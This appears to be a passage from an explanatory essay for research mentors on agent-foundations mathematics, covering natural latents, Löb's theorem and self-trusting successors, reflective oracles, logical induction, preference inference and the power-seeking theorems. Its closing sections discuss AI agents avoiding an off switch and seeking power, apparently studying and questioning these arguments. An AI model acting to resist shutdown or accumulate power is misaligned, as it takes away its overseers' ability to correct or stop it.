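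Now we resample from the kitchen. When the kitchen detector sounds, we toss a coin to decide whether to write "fire", and when it is silent, we write "no fire". Someone in the hall predicts what the note says. When the hall detector is silent, they should give "fire" a probability of about *s*/2. But if the toast is burning, the probability is one half, so they have badly underestimated it. Their average penalty is about *s*(½ ln(1/*s*) + 0.15).

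| Probability of a fire | Error before | Error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 |
| 1 in a million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.1 |

The ratio keeps growing as fires become rarer, but very slowly, and passes 9 only when *s* is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. An optimizer that tries probabilities of one in a thousand or one in a million would find nothing wrong. (The theorem also requires every combination of events to have some probability. Giving the impossible ones a far smaller probability than *s* hardly changes the table.)

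The example also suggests why KL divergence causes the problem. Before resampling, the hall detector is never silent during a fire, so the original errors give that combination no weight. After resampling, a silent hall detector and a note reading "fire" occur together with probability *s*/2. A commenter on the later repair gave the same explanation in general terms, noting that the theorem's assumptions average over the original distribution while its conclusion averages over the resampled one, which can give much more weight to events that were rare before.

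The detector example doesn't refute the conjecture that Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove. Whether there is a fire is already a deterministic latent, because the hall detector determines it completely and the kitchen detector nearly does. In Lakatos's terms, the example is a global counterexample to the resampling theorem but only a local one to the larger proof that used it. A mentee who wrote "counterexample found" without naming the statement it refutes could easily lead a mentor to give up on both the theorem and the conjecture.

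### What else depended on the result

The larger proof appeared the day after the faulty resampling theorem and depended on it. The proof resamples a latent so that one of the redundancy errors becomes exactly zero, improves it until no error can fall without another rising, and then merges any values that predict the same things. The resulting latent is deterministic. A reader asked whether this structure was found by looking at optimized latents on a computer. Wentworth said no, since optimized latents often lack it unless someone resamples them first.

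Wentworth and Lorell had also planned to largely abandon stochastic latents, and expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward". After looking into the counterexample, they were more than 80% confident that it exposed a fundamental and fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

The failure left some of the work intact. The forum version of *Natural Latents* says that the paper is an older one rebuilt around deterministic latents, and its basic guarantee of translation needs no resampling. Suppose that the mirror and Alice's skin each almost settle her latent, and that Bob's latent explains nearly all of the connection between the mirror and skin. Bob's latent must then already account for anything that both of them reveal. If the uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most δ given either observation, and Bob's latent leaves at most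 ε of the connection unexplained, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε + 2δ of uncertainty about Alice's. The proof takes a few lines and uses standard facts about entropy.

The researchers lost their reason for thinking that restricting the work to deterministic latents gave up little. Their older paper had used stochastic latents because they wanted results general enough to apply to the real world. A mentor should ask for this kind of list, with each later result marked as unaffected, unproved or false. The "unproved" label is easy to forget, but it applied to the larger theorem, which had lost its proof but had no known counterexample.

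### Changing the measure of error

Two weeks after learning of the mistake, Lorell published a repair in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions *P* and *Q* is half the KL divergence from *P* to their average plus half the KL divergence from *Q* to their average. Neither *P* nor *Q* can be more than twice the average, so the result never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however rare the outcomes are. Its square root also behaves like an ordinary distance, so Lorell could reuse the walk without the approximation.

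Suppose the mirror has a Jensen–Shannon error of *a* and your skin has an error of *b*. After resampling from the mirror, your skin's error is at most (2√*a* + √*b*)². If *a* and *b* are both ε, the bound is 9ε, as before. Lorell also proved a similar bound for mediation, which the original theorem hadn't covered. In the smoke detector example, the error is about 0.43*s* before resampling and 0.39*s* after, no matter how small *s* is.

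Lorell tested the bounds on three binary variables, using random examples and a search for counterexamples, and found no violations. That would be weak evidence alone, given what happened with the previous search. It is more convincing here because Lorell also has a proof that avoids the faulty step, and because the measure has a maximum of 0.69, so the tests can't have missed a huge penalty tied to a very small probability.

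Changing the measure until a counterexample disappears sounds like monster-barring, though someone could defend it by saying that KL divergence was the wrong definition to begin with. A person in the hall will still predict the note correctly almost every time, so in one ordinary sense the hall detector remains nearly redundant. One commenter thought people often use KL divergence for any comparison of two distributions, when it measures how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one. Another replied that this loss is exactly what matters for minds that need to compress and predict what they observe. If the reply is right, the detectors show a real failure and Lorell's theorem is about a different question.

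Lorell was open about the change. He wrote that Jensen–Shannon divergence looked somewhat ad hoc, that he wanted a more solid reason for choosing any measure, and that he and Wentworth weren't sure whether to switch. They also kept working with KL divergence. They conjectured that replacing a latent's distribution twice, once using the mirror and once using your skin, produces an error no larger than the sum of the two separate errors. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to a more general version, but they proved this one. It avoids the earlier problem by averaging over the original distribution throughout. For the detectors, the combined error is about 1.2*s*, below the limit of 1.39*s*.

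A mentee who changes a definition after a proof fails should record the old statement and its status next to the new one. Otherwise readers may think the change has fixed every result that depended on the original.

### The original conjecture in 2026

Gillen and Harwood kept trying to prove or refute the conjecture. For each pair of observed variables, their program searched for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic one, then compared the sums of their errors. With two possible values for each variable, the deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. With three values each, a long outer search over distributions found credible ratios of up to about 1.79.

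Gillen and Harwood had to be careful about the inner search, which often settled on a latent that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If that happens with the deterministic latent, the computed ratio is too large and the program reports a false counterexample. They found a few of these. If it happens with the stochastic latent, the computed ratio is too small and the program can miss a real counterexample.

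Gillen and Harwood's attempts at a proof failed in a different way from Wentworth and Lorell's. Some deterministic latents are always available. One is a constant, whose only error is the mutual information between the two observed variables. Another copies one variable, and its only error is the uncertainty about that variable given the other. Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of these errors, which would have proved the conjecture.

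A commenter described two strings of bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The simplest version has two bits in each string. The shared bit is a deterministic latent with no error, but the constant and both copies each have an error of one bit, so the fraction Gillen and Harwood wanted doesn't exist. The conjecture is clearly true for these strings, so the example shows only that the technique was too weak. A proof would have to consider deterministic latents that keep part of a variable and discard the rest.

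In August, Lorell (2026) announced a proof of the conjecture in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, after about a month of work with language models. The proof passed a check in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The proof shows that, for any two finite variables, the best deterministic latent has total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Contributors soon reduced this factor to 698 and then to 96.

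The true constant is at least 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed the worst cases again. This time the mistake was harmless, because Gillen and Harwood had presented their 1.82 as evidence and hadn't based a proof on it.

One contributor wanted a stronger theorem in which the deterministic latent must explain the connection between the variables at least as well as the stochastic one does. A fair coin and an unreliable report of how it landed show that this version is false. The stochastic latent shows the coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank, so it explains 1% of the connection. A constant explains none of it, so it doesn't qualify. Among the deterministic latents that do, a copy of the coin has the smallest redundancy error, which is 100 times the stochastic latent's. Showing the coin even less often makes this ratio arbitrarily large. But if the theorem allows a small fixed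 shortfall in how much the deterministic latent explains, the constant qualifies and this counterexample no longer works. The contributor began working on a weaker version.

Lorell describes the checked proof as unfit for people to read and gives no prose version. A reader asked why such a simple statement had no common-sense proof, and suggested that a theory that would make the proof short might be missing, or that the conjecture itself might be unnatural. Lorell did not know, but hoped that a simpler proof would help explain it.

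## Telling a real obstacle from an artifact of the formalism

A mentee who keeps failing to prove a result sometimes proves that it is impossible. That proof applies to the definitions it uses, so the mentee still has to check whether it applies to the original problem. If the obstacle disappears when someone states the same problem in another reasonable framework, it was an artifact of the formalism. This can be hard to judge, as in the natural latents work, where resampling failed under one measure of error and succeeded under another.

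The mentee can restate the problem in a second framework, or weaken the axioms one at a time. They can replace certainty with probability, or exact equality with approximation. They can also look for an existing system that does the supposedly impossible thing. A reformulation can remove an obstacle by removing the problem too, so the mentee should write down what each new framework gives up.

### A gate for self-improvement

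Suppose an AI system proposes changes to its own code and an automated gate accepts or rejects each one. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and nothing else.

In their proof, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. A gate that accepts the replacement has let through a program that is no better, and a gate that rejects it has blocked an improvement. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)

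Moser and colleagues then weakened the requirements. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list that contains at least one is also impossible. So is a gate that flips coins and decides wrongly up to a third of the time, because a program could simulate every sequence of flips and pick the more likely decision, which would give a gate that never errs.

A limit on running time removes the obstacle. If the score counts only what a program does in its first *T* steps, and the number of proposals is fixed, the gate can simulate them all. The awkward replacement is then harmless, because running the gate on itself requires it to simulate *T* of its own steps, and by the time it has done that it has used up its *T* steps and scored 0.

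The difficulty takes a different form when the gate has a time limit, as every real gate does. Moser and colleagues also constructed a series of updates in which the time-limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. A mentee who dismissed the impossibility as an artifact of unlimited computation would miss this gap between the two scores. The impossibility proof also depends on requiring both guarantees at once. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, and a more useful gate can be safe too if its designers accept missing some improvements.

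### Löb's theorem

The best-known dispute of this kind in agent foundations concerns a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a proof system that can do arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic. *T* can encode statements about its own proofs as statements about numbers, so it can express "*T* proves *P*", written □*P*. Anyone who trusts *T* believes that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true, which is written □*P* → *P*. Löb showed that *T* can prove □*P* → *P* only when it can already prove *P*.

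The proof uses a sentence *L* equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Such sentences exist in any system with enough arithmetic. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

1. By the definition of *L*, *T* proves that *L* implies (□*L* → *P*).
2. *T* can reason about its own proofs, so it also proves that □*L* and □□*L* together imply □*P*.
3. Whenever *T* proves something, it can prove that it has done so, and *T* can prove this general fact. So it proves □*L* → □□*L*, and with step 2 it proves □*L* → □*P*.
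4. With the starting assumption, *T* now proves □*L* → *P*.
5. This is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*. It can therefore prove □*L*, and step 4 gives *P*.

If *P* is the statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that *T* can prove its own consistency only if *T* is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

In *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to agents that act only on proofs. Suppose the warehouse robot takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. It plans to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T* and will deal with situations the robot can't foresee.

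Before building the successor, the robot must prove that building it is safe. The robot knows that the successor will take an action *b* only after proving that *b* is safe. To conclude that *b* is safe, the robot needs to prove "if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that *b* is safe.

Suppose *b* is driving a forklift through a closed door. If *T* is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the successor will never find a proof that *b* is safe, so it will never do it. But the robot can't prove that *T* is sound, so it would have to check every action the successor might consider, which would leave little need for a successor.

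The logician Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a machine deciding whether to rewrite its code can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound, so by this standard it can't justify leaving its code alone either.

### Ways round it and what they cost

The robot could build a successor that uses a weaker system. Call Peano arithmetic *T*₀, and let each later system *T*ₖ₊₁ be *T*ₖ plus the assumption that *T*ₖ is sound. An agent that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve one that uses *T*₉₉, and so on until the hundredth successor, which uses *T*₀. The sequence then has no weaker system for the next successor to use.

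Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each one can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of strength. But endless chains of trust can fail, as *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows with a series of agents whose only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. The first agent reasons that the second will act only if it has proved that someone will press the button. It trusts the second agent's proofs, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

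Commenters on that post disagreed about whether this matters. One doubted that real agents could keep leaving the press to the next agent forever. With only finitely many agents, the last one would have no one to rely on and would have to press. Discounting later presses also avoids the problem. If each step of waiting reduces the value of the press by 1%, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the first agent presses. But this changes the goal. One participant asked whether a wonderful civilization that eventually died could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Anyone who thinks no finite length of time would be enough can't use the discount.

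Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The drawback is that the machine can't improve the protected parts, even if they turn out to work badly.

Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referential sentences and three common rules about knowledge or belief, which correspond to the steps about □ in the proof above. Standard logics of knowledge, such as S4 and S5, contain all three rules, and adding the self-referential sentences makes them inconsistent. The paper presents two logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to give up the self-referential sentences or at least one of the rules, so the designer must decide which kind of reasoning about itself the agent can do without.

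The most productive change was to stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that high probability, unlike proof, can weaken with each step. If an agent gives 90% to *A* and 90% to "if *A* then *B*", it may give only 80% to *B*. An argument like Löb's combines several such steps, so it no longer works. Armstrong showed only that this particular obstacle doesn't stop probabilistic agents from trusting their successors, not that they can trust them.

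### Replacing truth with probability

Probability had already helped with a related theorem. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no language able to express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes a description of the usual responses from a paper by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Most logicians discuss truth in a second, more powerful language, which cannot define its own truth either. Others accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but this also leaves many useful statements without truth values, and there is no way to test within the language which ones. Christiano and his co-authors instead let the language refer to P, the probability that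 a reasoner gives to each sentence.

They required the reasoner to know its own probabilities, P, almost exactly. If P(φ) lies strictly between two numbers *a* and *b*, the reasoner must be certain that it does. To see how this avoids the paradox, let φ be the sentence "P(φ) is less than 0.3". If P(φ) were less than 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore of φ, so P(φ) would be 1. If P(φ) were more than 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that φ is false, so P(φ) would be 0. Both are contradictions, so P(φ) is exactly 0.3. The reasoner is certain that the value lies between 0.299 and 0.301, or in any narrower range around 0.3, but it can't be certain that the value is exactly 0.3. It assigns a 30% chance to the value being very slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to it being at or above 0.3.

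At this point, we lose only the ability to make exact statements about P. In a discussion of the result, one of the researchers compared this to programming, where nobody relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky describes how four researchers found the result. Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where they proved that version after version either couldn't work or wouldn't help a self-modifying AI. A promising version appeared a day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky thinks they would have published only more impossibility results if they hadn't expected that a rational agent ought to be able to do this somehow. A mentor can encourage the same attitude by asking, after each impossibility proof, which condition the mentee would be most willing to drop.

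A reformulation that works also needs checking. A reader noticed that the main theorem, as printed, covered only sentences that don't mention P. That version was trivial, because a function that gave every sentence a probability of 0 or 1 would have satisfied it. The proof did establish the stronger statement, and the researchers corrected the wording.

The difficulty that Tarski found partly remains. P satisfies the principle, but a reasoner might also want to believe that P does. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a reasoner of this kind must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies an internal version of the principle. The researchers had hoped to gain more self-knowledge by starting with a small probability for that claim and repeatedly updating on it, which can't work if the probability is zero.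 Yudkowsky also warned that the Löbian obstacle remained. The proof that P exists gives no way to compute it, and nobody had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

### An ideal reasoner that can include itself

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced around 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so the environments it considers don't include any that contain another AIXI. It gives those environments probability zero, and no evidence can raise that probability.

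Game theorists call the general version the grain of truth problem. Players need beliefs that give positive probability to what the other players will actually do, including players who reason as well as they do. Making the list longer doesn't help. If an agent considers every environment computable with a powerful oracle (an imaginary device that answers questions no program can), it needs a still more powerful oracle to choose its actions, so it is again missing from its own list.

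*Reflective Oracles*, by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano (2015), replaced this hierarchy with a single oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that these random answers avoid the paradoxes.

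For example, suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always said yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and one that always said no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. If the oracle says yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability equals the threshold. These are the same proportions as in the probabilistic version of Tarski's problem.

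Randomness didn't fix the self-improvement gate because a program could simulate all of the gate's coin flips. But no program can simulate a reflective oracle, so the program above can only get one random answer from it and act on that answer.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, uses these oracles to solve the problem. Its list contains all environments that are computable with a reflective oracle. Leike explains in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that the best policy for an agent with this list is also computable with a reflective oracle. The list therefore contains environments in which other agents reason just as well as this one, and the original obstacle came from the choice of list.

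Later papers extended this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) covers a wide range of games, including ones whose rules the players don't know, and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles and a variant of them for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions. Earlier work on Self-AIXI hadn't shown that the agent's own policy was among its hypotheses.

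"Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. The oracles are therefore less exotic than their name suggests, but still of no practical use. Abram Demski, who works on trust between agents, objects in *Seeking collaborators* that the oracles allow a kind of "prophecy", in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any other, including itself. An agent that can foresee everything its successor will do can easily trust it, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents to trust successors they can't predict in detail, a requirement known as the Vingean principle.

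The procrastination paradox also affects these agents. Suppose each agent presses the button only if the oracle assigns a later press a probability below 1. An oracle that assigns probability 1 to a later press at every step is then consistent, even though no agent ever presses the button.

### What logical induction settled

Neither probabilistic truth nor reflective oracles give a reasoner beliefs that a computer could calculate. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) looked for the assumption responsible for this. They began with a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which has three axioms. Every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1. The probability that one of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. And the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that one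 of the first *n* numbers has it.

Such probabilities cannot be defined within arithmetic, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem. The framework also assumes that every possible world contains exactly the ordinary natural numbers, and Mercier and colleagues show that this assumption already implies the third axiom. A mentee would naturally try dropping each axiom in turn, but dropping the third alone changes nothing. Anyone who weakens axioms one at a time should first check that they are independent.

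Mercier and colleagues then rebuilt the framework using provability instead of truth. The new probabilities are definable in arithmetic, but no program can compute them.

This second obstacle is much harder to remove. Suppose the probabilities are 1 for every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves and 0 for every sentence it refutes, and a program could calculate them to within 0.1. The program could then divide all sentences into two groups, with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other. Logicians have known for decades that no program can do this.

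*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, avoids the problem by requiring consistency only in the long run. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to more and more mathematical sentences the longer it runs. The early probabilities can contradict each other, but no efficient strategy for betting against them can make unlimited money while risking only a fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a program can meet this condition, and that meeting it makes the probabilities consistent in the limit.

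A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. Even if it now considers a sentence unlikely, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 95% or more on the assumption that it will later give it more than 95%. This is close to what the warehouse robot needed and couldn't prove.

Garrabrant and colleagues tested it on the sentence "my future probability for this sentence is less than 0.5". If the inductor assumes that the sentence's future probability will be exactly 0.5, it gives the sentence a very low probability, which is right because the sentence would then be false. If it assumes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same work, explains that the self-trust theorem lets the inductor access its future beliefs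 only with limited precision. As with probabilistic truth, giving up exactness prevents the contradiction.

Logical induction gives a computable reasoner a way to hold sensible beliefs about its own reasoning, but not a way to choose actions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so it makes little sense to follow commitments based on them. The inductor also can't easily plan for the different states of belief it might reach. At any time it has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has a probability for.

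### Theorems about trust without proof

Demski and colleagues set logical induction aside and asked when an agent that maximizes expected utility would want to modify itself. They assume that results depend only on how the agent behaves, so for an agent that plans its whole policy at once, a policy that includes self-modification does no better than one that produces the same behaviour without it. However, such an agent doesn't need to trust anyone, because it has already planned every later choice.

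The harder case is an agent that makes one choice at a time. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It may choose red twice, and would have been glad to modify itself beforehand. Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination failures don't occur, and prove that the agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that each modification changes only one later choice.

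The proof doesn't require the agent to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. But it relies on a similar assumption, that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as if it already knew which action was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports that the assumption can be slightly wrong, because an agent whose estimate is off by at most ε never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. This improves on the logical version, where a single contradiction lets a proof system prove anything.

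### Was the Löbian obstacle real?

Some researchers think that the Löbian work mostly studied its own formalism. Bill Hibbard argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI's recent successes came from moving from logic to statistical learning. He also argued that an agent proving something about the world has to assume probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory, so its conclusions are no more trustworthy than a statistical calculation. His first point has grown stronger since then. His second doesn't apply to pure mathematics, as he acknowledges, but the robot's question about its successor involves both mathematics and the world.

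An AI might rewrite itself many times, and defenders of the work argue that ordinary human confidence may not be good enough for that. People trust their future selves without any proof, so they seem to do what is supposedly impossible, but they don't redesign their own brains a billion times. If each redesign had a one-in-a-billion chance of a disastrous mistake, a billion redesigns would have about a 63% chance of at least one. Formal proof is an obvious way to get more confidence.

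Demski still wants to solve the problem, but he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. In *Seeking collaborators*, a call for mentees at AI Safety Camp, he writes that probabilistic results seem strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents. One commenter preferred to leave part of the learning algorithm fixed and avoid full self-improvement. Demski replied that unless we know what algorithm a system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement.

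The history supports Demski's position fairly well. The theorem that stopped the warehouse robot depends on certainty, so it no longer stops agents that reason with probabilities. But the problem of trusting a successor whose actions nobody can foresee has come up in every later framework. Reflective oracles avoid it by making the successor predictable, and the 2025 theorem largely assumes that trust.

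When Demski wrote the call, he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. He thought mentees could approach several of the subgoals as ordinary mathematics, although new theorems would also need new philosophical ideas.

### A result that has survived reformulation

In many alignment proposals, an AI learns what people want by watching what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what a person wants. They treat behaviour as the result of a person's preferences and the way that person turns preferences into actions. People are not perfectly rational, so the AI has to infer both.

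Suppose someone always takes the stairs at work instead of the lift. They may prefer the stairs and be good at getting what they want, prefer the lift and be perfectly bad at getting it, or have no preference and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour.

More data doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to match whatever the person does in any building. Adding probabilities and favouring simple explanations doesn't help either. The habit explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and an instruction to follow it. The other two need the same description and a rule that rewards or penalizes the person for matching it. All three are almost as short as the shortest description of the behaviour. The true explanation has to produce the same behaviour and also separate real preferences from real mistakes, so we have no reason to expect it to be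 shorter.

Approximation also fails, because the explanations lead to opposite actions. An AI trying to help would keep the stairs clear if it accepted the first explanation and send the lift if it accepted the second.

On the last test, people do manage to work out what other people want, but they bring assumptions to the task, such as that others are roughly like them, or that someone who swears after losing a game wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. The human example is consistent with the theorem because it shows that the problem becomes manageable with an extra premise.

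Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that physicists could not, by a parallel argument, separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial state. The comparison is fair, but a physicist who separates the two in an odd way can still make correct predictions, while an AI that mistakes a person's errors for preferences will pursue the wrong goal.

In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. Their methods needed either some tasks where the preferences were already known or the assumption that people act close to optimally.

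## From a valid theorem to a claim about AI systems

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants. Someone who concludes from this that chatbots can't work out what people want is also assuming that chatbots start without the normative assumptions people use. But a chatbot may have picked these up from human writing.

An assumption like this is a bridge premise. A claim about real AI systems depends on it, but it isn't part of the theorem. If it is false, the claim may be wrong even though the proof is correct, and rechecking the proof won't reveal the problem.

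To find the bridge premises, the mentee can write the theorem on the left side of a page, with all its definitions and assumptions, and the conclusion they want on the right. Wherever the two sides differ, they write down what would have to be true to get from one to the other. Then they note their evidence for each premise, which may be an experiment, another theorem, an analogy or nothing. An argument can be weak even when each of its premises is plausible. If a conclusion needs four independent premises and each is 80% likely, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

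### The power-seeking theorems

In the toy model of the off switch, an agent with random goals usually avoided "off" because blocking the switch left more outcomes open. Suppose the agent reaches a fork where going left switches it off for good and going right lets it settle in any of three places. It cares only about its long-run average reward, and the four end states get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a random order. "Off" gets the 4 in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18 (three quarters), the agent goes right.

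In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues generalized this argument. They start with any reward function and count the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then, under some further conditions, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one. This bound is weaker than three quarters, but it applies to much bigger environments. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. For most reward functions, the best long-run policy therefore avoids dying immediately, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's score.

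In the paper, "power" means the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward an agent can get from a given state onwards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can only stay off has a power of 1/2, and one that can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Turner and colleagues state that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and that they do not yet understand when such policies would take power from others. The paper is popularly read as showing that advanced AI systems will seek power and resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues encouraged this reading to some extent. They wrote that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, and conjectured that they would gather resources at the expense of others.

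| In the theorem | In the conclusion | Bridge premise |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is the best possible one for its reward function | A trained system is capable but imperfect | Trained systems make the same choice as optimal ones when shutdown is at stake |
| Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally | Developers influence which goals a system ends up with | Goals that favour staying on are still common after training |
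| "Off" is one end state and staying on leads to several | The real world has no official list of end states | The states in the model match the differences the system cares about |
| Power is the average reward an agent could get | Power is control over people | Systems increase the first by taking the second |

The premises about optimality and random goals look especially doubtful. Developers use the reward to adjust a network's parameters during training, but the network may end up pursuing something other than reward, or may just learn habits that happened to do well. Finding the best possible policy in anything like the real world would also take an infeasible amount of computation.

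Developers also don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Suppose that training is ten times as likely to produce each of the six orders that put "off" on top as each of the other 18. The agent then goes left about 77% of the time, and the theorem is still true. Turner and colleagues noted that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

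Turner at first defended the study of optimal policies as a useful simplification. He argued that if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying on, a capable but imperfect agent can see it too. A critic replied that an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet listing the right move for every situation than a simplified version of skill. Turner now thinks the critic was right and has called it a serious error not to have listened. He has added disclaimers to the paper, but he still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

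In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published a sequel that requires the agent to be retargetable rather than optimal, meaning that changing its goal can redirect its choices. For example, an imperfect agent might consider only two of the four end states, picked at random, and head for the better one. Averaged over all 24 orders, it chooses each end state equally often, so it still goes right three quarters of the time. An agent that goes left whatever its goal is not retargetable, and the argument doesn't apply to it. Retargetability is a much more believable premise than optimality. But the sequel still counts rearranged goals equally, so anyone who applies it to trained systems needs evidence about the goals that training produces.

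Some people who expect AI to be dangerous try to avoid needing that evidence by counting plans instead of goals. They argue that most plans that would achieve something extremely ambitious would also kill everyone, whoever carried them out. Turner answers that "most" then depends on how an AI picks among plans. An AI that refuses to use dangerous plans might succeed less often, but it would not pick at random from all the plans that work. The available plans determine how much success it gives up by being safe, but whether it accepts that loss depends on how it chooses.

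The remaining premises are about what power means and how to count states. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power can help with many goals even if not many agents pursue it, and that agents can pursue it without going so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that seeks power in the technical sense may only be improving its ability to save whales.

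Thorstad's example replaces "off" with Dreamland, a set of harmless internal states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If nine of the twelve possible end states are in Dreamland and rewards are assigned at random, the best end state is in Dreamland three quarters of the time, so most goals now favour going left, into Dreamland. If such counts predict behaviour, people could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do.

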